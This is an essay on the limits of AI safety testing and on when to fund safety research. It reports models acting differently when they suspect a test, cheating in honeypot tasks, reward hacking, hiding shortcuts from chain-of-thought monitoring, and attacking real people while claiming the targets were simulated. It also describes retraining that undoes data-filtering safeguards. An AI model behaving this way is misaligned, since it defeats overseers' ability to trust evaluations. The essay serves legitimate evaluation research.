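A language model, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, may recognise that it is being tested. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that this awareness had already affected the results of tests for misalignment.

AISI's evidence on how well models recognise tests is mixed. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported that models did little better than chance when asked to tell AISI's test sessions from its staff's real coding sessions. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reported that frontier models were getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.

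Testers need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use as well as during tests, because frequent suspicion doesn't by itself make a test misleading. To use invented figures, a model that suspects a test in 96% of tests, and equally often in real use, can't tell the two apart, so its behaviour in tests may be a fair sample. If it suspected a test in only 1% of real tasks, it could behave well only in tests. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly argues that researchers can't validate methods for detecting test awareness without data from real use.

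Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. By its count, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) quotes these numbers in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test could make a better or worse choice than it would have made otherwise.

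The rule of three can show how much a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence from a test. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing. If it completes 3,000 runs without a failure but suspects a test in 43% of them, 1,710 informative runs remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 570. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only 120 remain, and the bound is 1 in 40. The loss is tolerable at 43%, but at 96% the test is nearly worthless for bounding rare failures.

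But awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In both settings, an agent in the middle of a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

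Models may behave differently in tests than in real use because they misidentify what the tests measure. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score, but telling it the test's true purpose raised the score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

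A small outside experiment suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) studied honeypots, which are test tasks that offer a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

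peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, despite a rate near zero on most of the honeypots. A lab that used only honeypots could have formed too good an opinion of it. Specialists disagree about how much such tests show, as UK AISI found when it interviewed 25 experts from companies, government, universities and non-profits.

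Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by lowering every score a little. The correction would raise scores in Hsu and Arnesen's tests and lower them in peralice's honeypots.

Tests are better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than that it has a dangerous tendency. A model that breaks into a network during a test must have the skill to do so, however the prompt was phrased. But a model that misbehaves in a test might still behave well in real use.

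*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives testers good reason not to excuse bad behaviour just because a model writes that nothing is real. The researchers recreated an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

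OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated release, and audits by people or systems trying to provoke failures. Combining methods helps because one may catch what another misses, but it helps less if the system's suspicion that it is being tested distorts several of them at once.

### When penalties hide the evidence

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can often see when that reasoning includes a suspicion of being tested. Reading this text, which researchers call the chain of thought, is the easiest way around opacity because a tester who sees "this looks like an evaluation" doesn't have to interpret the model's weights. But the text is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing, and developers could accidentally make it unreliable.

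If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts in training and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning too, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but take as many as before. A tester who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

Training reinforces whatever behaviour avoids a penalty. If a model is penalised when its reasoning reveals a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text, and the second may be easier. A developer can reduce the risk of hidden shortcuts by never penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This means leaving unpleasant text alone, but it preserves evidence that testers might otherwise lose.

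How opaque a model is may therefore depend partly on how its developer trains it, and opacity can increase. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers reply to the sceptics that people can learn to read at least parts of a network. While a model processes text, its layers produce temporary numbers called activations. A common technique is to record the activations for two kinds of text, such as obvious tests and ordinary conversations, and look for a consistent difference. If researchers find one, they can watch for it in new conversations, and they can also suppress it to see whether the model behaves differently.

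Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from this sort of reading. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This method can detect a suspicion that the model never states, which reading its chain of thought cannot.

Suppression experiments give stronger evidence because they change the supposed cause and observe the effect. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes Anthropic's account of one such experiment from the system card of an earlier Claude model. Researchers suppressed a pattern in the network that distinguished testing from conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so the change probably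 wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. With the pattern suppressed, the model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 normally did, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was, but they hadn't hidden behaviour far outside the range Anthropic already knew.

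For a safety lab, this is an advance on counting failures. A tester who suspects that a model behaves well only because it is being tested can now run an experiment to check. But suppressing one pattern doesn't guarantee that the model no longer detects the test. Anthropic tried several patterns related to awareness, and only one had a substantial effect. The model may also represent being tested in another way that nobody has found.

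Researchers can find a pattern inside a model that is associated with being tested and show that it affects behaviour. But if they search for a pattern associated with deception and find nothing, the model may be honest, or they may have searched for the wrong thing. They also can't yet work out from a frontier model's weights how it will answer every untried request, as the bank's programmer could with withdrawals. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that a guarantee covering every request would need major breakthroughs.

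In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI concluded that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, partly because people can interpret some of what happens inside them. But a different design could make a model's internal patterns much harder to interpret. The institute judged that newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the losses in oversight it expected.

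Interpretability also requires more access than ordinary testing. Anyone with an account can question a model, but suppressing a pattern requires control over the model's internal computations. For a closed model, an outside lab needs the company to provide that control or run the experiment on the lab's behalf. Researchers then have to recheck their findings on each new model, because a pattern found in one set of weights may not work the same way in the next.

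## Is a lab's work out of date before it can be used?

An update or a new tool can make a lab's result wrong about the model it tested. If users switch to a newer model, the result stays correct but becomes less useful.

### More computing time for the same model

A model can do more in use than it did in testing, even if nobody alters it, because users can let it work for longer. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write on each task. The cap keeps tests affordable and comparable, but an attacker can let the model use more.

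AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their token caps on hacking tasks. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher cap, attempts cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

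In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to other subjects. Increasing the tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it crashes. Low token limits may therefore distort tests of hacking more than tests of medical advice.

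The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that worry a lab most. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks on a company network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

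AISI summarises hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford such long runs, so a score can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

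Testers can keep a score useful for longer by measuring performance at several budgets. If performance levels off as the budget grows, a user with a larger budget probably won't get much more out of the model. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Developers also improve a model without giving it a new name. After AISI had reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. The model's name in a test report may therefore not tell readers which version the lab tested.

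### Safeguards that people can remove

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request before the model answers. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download this "open-weight" model, delete the checks and train it further. The company can't recall the copies, so any weakness a lab finds later will remain in them.

Developers have looked for safeguards that would survive malicious training. One is data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In August 2025 the AI Security Institute was hopeful about filtering. It had worked with the research group EleutherAI and Oxford University on *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious training as defences added later. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information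 if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A lab that tested such a model without a search tool would have missed this.

A team from AISI and several universities then tested filtering on models for biology in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). These models learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and biologists can use them to predict what a mutation will do. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses in the training data.

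Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but had little effect on their performance with other proteins. It hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models. With filtering, going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins only 36% as much as it did without filtering. For other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large.

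The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. This restored almost all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Recovery took three to six times as much computation for that model as for the second-largest, so filtering might be a serious obstacle in much larger models.

The $80 figure leaves out the cost of finding the right data, though for proteins most of it is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single design and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. An attacker might also find a cheaper method than theirs. But the result matters for release decisions, because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight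 biological models* (2026).

The study also suggests that restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses may be a longer-lasting safeguard, provided the data isn't already public. When the researchers left only some families of virus out of the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, so training on the others did little to make up for the missing data.

This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that a fix can fail after release. It also shows that a lab can learn this in advance by attacking the safeguard with the tools and training that users will have. If a lab reported only that a filtered model performs badly on viral proteins, the report would be out of date as soon as somebody retrained the model. Reporting that retraining costs $80 already takes that change into account.

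Safeguards on closed models are also useful for only a limited time, because open models eventually catch up. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model may therefore keep a given hacking skill from attackers for only a few months.

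### How quickly new models replace old ones

Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models from the start of 2026 to 22 September, or one every 19 days, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more over the same period. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

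Users also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of about six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers. If use kept falling at that rate, a model would have about 5% of its original traffic after six months. Software developers probably switch faster than most organisations, so a hospital or a bank may use the same model for much longer.

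AISI does not seem to publish how long its evaluations take, but its publication dates give some idea of the delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published a study of the model's behaviour in simulated attacks 25 days later, on 28 September. In between, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The 25 days may include writing and review. AISI may also have told OpenAI about the findings sooner, but the public got the study only after these newer models were out.

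Rapid replacement has one benefit for safety. If a lab finds a flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it in the next version, and most users may be on that version within a couple of months. With an open-weight model, though, someone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old copy.

### How much ability grows while a result waits

If the ability of the best models doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the *L* months between a test and the use of its result. With invented figures of *d* = 4 and *L* = 6, that factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

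Several groups have measured *d* for the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a doubling time of about eight months for hacking tasks. By February 2026 AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. METR's data imply 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested hacking with ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

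Growth in the best models' time horizon while a result waits:

| Measured doubling time | After 25 days | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, late 2025) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.2 months (METR's data, in AISI) | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

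A 25-day delay matters little at any of these rates, but a six-month delay matters a lot. Estimates of the rates also go out of date. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February and published it in May, by which time Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had clearly exceeded the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Token caps affect the rate too, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, it would fall to about 2.9 months, and ability would grow roughly fourfold in six months.

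All these figures are uncertain. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model whose time horizon has doubled also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, because real companies defend their networks and AISI's test networks had no active defenders.

The growth matters most for reassuring results. If a lab finds that a model can break into a certain kind of network, later models usually can too, although AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. But a finding that the best available models can't break in holds only for a limited time, so a lab could give it an expiry date.

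For example, suppose officials decide that they need new defences once models can complete 16-hour hacking tasks. If a test finds that the current time horizon is 2 hours, the horizon has to double three times to reach 16 hours, which would take about 14 months at 4.7 months per doubling. But if the test used a low token cap and the true horizon is 14 hours, they have about four weeks. The low cap would make them overestimate their time to prepare by 13 months, so in this case a careful test published a few weeks late would be far more useful than a quick one published immediately.

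### Why laws fall further behind

The pacing problem is severe for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A doubling time of eight months gives growth of about 23 times over three years, and one of 4.7 months gives about 200 times. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but even the lower figure is a good reason not to write today's test scores into a law.

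The same report describes a rule that is already becoming outdated. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much computation developers used to train them. This made sense when developers improved models mainly by using more computation in training. Now they can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and the rule doesn't count that computation.

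Competition adds to the time pressure. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, so a lab that needs another month can't always get it.

The report itself shows how quickly evidence ages. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. It said agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By July, AISI's figures for hacking, a related skill, were 2 or 14 hours, depending on the token cap. But the report's explanation of why laws lag behind still holds, because it doesn't depend on these numbers.

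How out of date a result becomes also depends on who uses it. A developer can respond to a weak safeguard within days, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI works with, can update its advice to businesses without waiting for Parliament. A lab's scores are best suited to quick decisions like these. Lawmakers need something that stays useful for longer, such as a requirement that developers test each new model with current methods.

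### Which outputs last

The argument that a lab's work goes out of date is mostly about scores. A weather forecast is useless a week later, but forecasters can use the same instruments and skills to make another. Labs have similar tools and skills that they can reuse. The lifetimes below are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have measured them systematically.

| Output | Likely useful life | What makes it go out of date |
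|---|---|---|
| A single test score | Weeks or months | A new model, an update or a higher token cap |
| A measured trend | Months | New models that break the trend |
| A set of test tasks | Months to a year or two | Models that solve nearly all of them |
| A method of elicitation | Years, with revisions | Models that respond differently to extra effort |
| Testing software | Years, with maintenance | Neglect, or a very different kind of AI |
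| Trained staff and working relationships | Years | Resignations, budget cuts or lost trust |

A set of tasks stays useful longer than a score because testers can reuse it on new models. But it stops being useful once every good model passes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest standard hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the low token cap. AISI has since built harder tests, and in December reported that OpenAI's newest models had beaten Zero Energy, the hardest of its test networks.

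Elicitation methods can also become outdated. Until November 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its result, so a low token cap sensibly saved money. After that, the same cap hid much of what new models could do. Measuring performance at several caps and checking whether it is still rising is a more general method that would have worked both before and after the change.

Lab staff who have learned to set up a fair test, or to spot when a model has cheated, should be able to use those skills on models that don't exist yet.

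Working relationships can last too. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Their partnership had by then lasted through name changes at both institutes and a change of US president. But such relationships depend on goodwill and can end quickly. AISI seems to have lost one when Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from it in September.

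### Has Inspect outlived the models it was built for?

AISI's testing software, Inspect, can stay useful as models change because none of its functions depend on a particular model. AISI released it free of charge in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up tests with many steps, run them on different models, score the results and keep a detailed record. They can run the same test on this year's model and next year's.

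Other testers have adopted Inspect. METR has built its own testing platform on top of it and contributes to its code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had spent a year developing its own software, but after a three-month trial it decided to build all its new tests in Inspect instead, according to its post *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. AISI quotes Apollo as saying that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. AISI also reports that other government institutions use the software. In Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers of Inspect's companion library of ready-made tests name the American centre, CAISI, among the library's users.

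AISI and the maintainers have an interest in showing that people use their work, so the statements from METR and Apollo are stronger evidence. Both have their own expertise in testing, and Apollo gave up an alternative it had already invested in. Download figures are weaker evidence. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* counts about 115 million downloads, but this includes downloads by automated systems that may fetch a new copy every time they check a piece of code.

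Inspect has outlasted the models of spring 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced their flagship models many times since then, but programmers were still updating Inspect in September 2026, when they released AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The companion library grew from more than 90 tests in September 2025 to more than 200 by June 2026, and the library's maintainers released AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November.

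Inspect has lasted partly because people keep working on it. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program, and its version number suggests they have updated it hundreds of times. If they stopped, Inspect would probably become hard to use within a few years as AI developers changed how their models connect to other programs. Because so many groups use it, a hidden error in its scoring could affect METR, Apollo and several governments at once.

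Software like this can also shorten the delay that leaves scores out of date. A lab that already has a safe place to run an agent, and a way to score and record what it does, can start testing a new model sooner. In June 2026 AISI published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing system, so that other labs don't have to build one from scratch. It has also released optstop, a program that ends a test once the result is precise enough and directs computing time to where the result is still uncertain.

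## What is safety research worth before the systems it is meant for exist?

Testing software and trained staff can outlast the models a lab first used them on. Some researchers also work on the safety of AI systems that nobody has built yet. They may waste years if they guess wrong about what those systems will be like, but they may have too little time left if they wait until the systems arrive. Deciding when to fund this research poses the same Collingridge dilemma as deciding when to pass a law.

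### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks it is usually better to wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people mostly deal with a technology's problems as they appear. To control a system, they have usually needed to know in detail how it works, which nobody can know before it exists. A funder who waits can also invest the money and pay for more research later.

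Hanson expects many AI failures to be easy to notice. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon find out and replace it.

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done nothing useful, and he thought it would have been crazy for them to found a field of nuclear studies. Engineers do study disasters that have never happened, for example by going through every combination of faults that could wreck a nuclear plant. But Hanson pointed out that they need a particular design to do this, because they have to know which pipes could burst.

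He wanted there to be some researchers, because someone has to keep asking whether the time has come. He thought a dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, could do that.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in 2023. TechSpot quotes him comparing AI safety to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he said that decades of careful engineering had made airliners very safe, but that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. TIME's editors noted that the trial and error that made airliners safe had killed thousands of passengers.

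Aviation could learn from its crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and usually left wreckage to examine. The same is true of car crashes, Hanson's favourite comparison. Waiting to learn from accidents is much less attractive when the first serious one could be a pandemic.

The history of jets also gives some support to early research. In 1930 nobody could have tested a jet airliner, and anyone who wrote a safety manual for one would probably have wasted the effort. But engineers had been studying metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed two Comets, the first model of jet airliner. The earlier research didn't save the passengers, but it helped investigators work out why the planes had broken up.

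LeCun didn't object to tests before release, either. He told TIME that it would be stupid to put a thousand people on an untested jet and hope for the best. He said he had thought for years about how to make advanced AI safe, and his plan was to build in objectives that a system could not violate.

### When there is no time to wait

Hanson allows one main exception, for progress that is very "lumpy", meaning it comes in a few huge jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who used to debate him, feared that a single system might suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. If that could happen without warning, people would have to prepare in advance, because they would never see a smaller version of the problem.

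If human-level AI arrives in one jump that is equally likely to come in any year, and the average wait is 200 years, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. Hanson considered that high enough to justify doing something now. If progress is steady instead, people can see that they are only halfway there and still have time. He thought steady progress was far more likely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

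In 2019 Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks much too long, given the hacking tasks models already complete. His argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on that forecast, and AI has in fact improved fairly steadily on many measures.

But even steady progress can leave researchers too little time between the first sign of a problem and the first serious harm. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double nearly 13 times during a doctorate, which takes about five years. A lab that began recruiting students only when it saw a problem would get its specialists long after it needed them, even if progress never jumped. Hanson's exception therefore seems too narrow.

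### Ord's reasons for starting early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered which work to do first. He begins with what he calls nearsightedness, which supports Hanson's view. People see distant threats only vaguely, so someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

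But Ord also gives several reasons for starting early. One is that early work can steer later work. Noticing that a field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort in its second year than in its twentieth. Another is that people and organisations can use new skills for longer if they acquire them sooner.

Fields also take years to grow. Early members recruit others, who recruit more, and Ord thought that an hour spent growing the field could produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Hanson agrees that fields take time to build but thinks people should build them only shortly before they need them. So the two disagree mainly about how soon the field will be needed. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

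Finally, researchers have to do some work in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth, no matter how many of them there are. If a safety problem needs five discoveries, each building on the last, a thousand researchers in the final year may not make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this reason, because he didn't know how many years ahead such work has to begin.

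His conclusion about research on specific risks was fairly close to Hanson's, in that he wanted to leave most of it until later. In the early years, he wanted people to concentrate on steering the field, improving their skills and recruiting.

He later added that early research on specific risks is also insurance against AI arriving sooner than expected. If it does, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, and the tenth researcher on a neglected problem usually adds more than the thousandth. In the newer essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

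### A small model of the choice

A simple model shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a researcher can spend a year on a problem either now or once the relevant AI system exists. The early work has a probability *r* of being useful for the real system. If it is useful, it is worth *k* years of late work, because it has guided other people's work or given them something to build on. Otherwise, it is worth nothing. The expected value of the early year is then *rk* late years, so working early is better when *rk* is greater than 1.

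| Chance of transfer (*r*) | Value if it transfers (*k*) | Expected value (*rk*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | Late work |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | Early work |

People who expect four out of five early projects to produce nothing useful can still disagree about whether to fund them. At that success rate (*r* = 0.2), the break-even value of *k* is 5.

Hanson's point about investment raises the standard for early work. If money grows by 3% a year after inflation, a funder who waits *t* years can buy 1.03ᵗ times as much research. Early work with an expected value of 1.6 then loses its advantage if it is done more than about 16 years too early.

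The risk of running out of time lowers the standard that early work has to meet. If the system has a probability *q* of arriving before anyone can do the late work, a year of late work is worth only 1 − *q* in expectation. Early work with *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, which seemed a poor choice, would break even at *q* = 0.4.

Ord's own guesses cover a much wider range. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, what researchers work on matters far more than whether they start early.

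A funder also has to accept that many projects will fail. If *r* = 0.2, the chance that none of five independent projects transfers is 33%. With 20 projects, the chance falls to about 1%. But if all 20 assume the same design for future AI and that assumption is wrong, they may all fail.

### From backflips to chatbots

Learning from human preferences is probably the best-known example of early safety research that carried over to later systems. In 2017, it was hard to tell an AI system what to do if nobody could write the goal as a formula. A programmer can give a system points for winning a game, but it isn't clear how to award points for scrambling an egg well.

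Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried to get round this by asking people to compare short video clips. The team, which came from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked as follows:

1. The system tried out some behaviour in an Atari game or as a simulated robot.
2. A person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
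3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people chose.
4. The system learned to behave in ways that earned high scores from the reward model, and the cycle continued.

The reward model's scores are used to predict which clip a person will prefer. If clip A has a total score of *a* and clip B has a total of *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). This is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A is ahead by 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

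A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although nobody had a good formula for scoring one. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

The group did not train a chatbot in that experiment. It also tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. By 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues) described the method as the main way developers adjusted their best language models before release, and named GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. To train these models, people compared two replies instead of two clips.

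The method transferred because it needed only a person who could tell which of two outputs was better, whatever kind of system produced them. This is good evidence that research doesn't have to wait for the final design. It is weaker evidence for research done long in advance, because Christiano and colleagues experimented on working systems, as Hanson would recommend, and the first famous chatbot appeared only about five years later.

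The method has also solved only part of the problem, because a system that learns from human approval can learn to do whatever people mistake for good work. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp an object by judging flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of reaching for the object, and they couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even without a time limit.

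### Reward hacking, ten years later

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took a different approach and listed five problems that they thought researchers could already study. They illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
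- Scalable oversight: its owners can't check every decision, such as whether it threw away something valuable.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in a socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office prove dangerous in a factory.

Reward hacking had already happened in simple systems. In one experiment, a program was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

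Reward hacking is still common in 2026. The "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 was a form of it. Amodei and colleagues described the problem ten years earlier using imaginary robots, and their description also applies to language models. They suggested about a dozen partial remedies and admitted that a full solution seemed very difficult. No complete remedy has been found since.

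One of those suggestions, the "trip wire", looks especially far-sighted. A trip wire is a weakness that researchers plant on purpose and monitor to see whether a system exploits it. The suggestion came with a warning that a capable enough system might recognize the trap and avoid it. The honeypot tests that peralice ran on Claude Fable 5.2 used the same idea and met much the same difficulty.

The value of naming a problem is hard to estimate, and nobody can say how many years of work Amodei and colleagues saved by describing reward hacking early. Developers would surely have noticed it without their paper, because it makes products worse. But the paper may have helped researchers recognise separate oddities as one problem and start work on it sooner, which is Ord's argument about steering a field.

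### A bet on another kind of AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, started much earlier. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to safety, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. This was probably one of the easiest large changes of direction in the field's history, and it supports Ord's view that people should check their direction early.

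From 2013, MIRI focused on what it calls Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how agents reason and make decisions. One question is how an agent should reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider. MIRI aimed to understand intelligent agents regardless of the technology people eventually used to build them.

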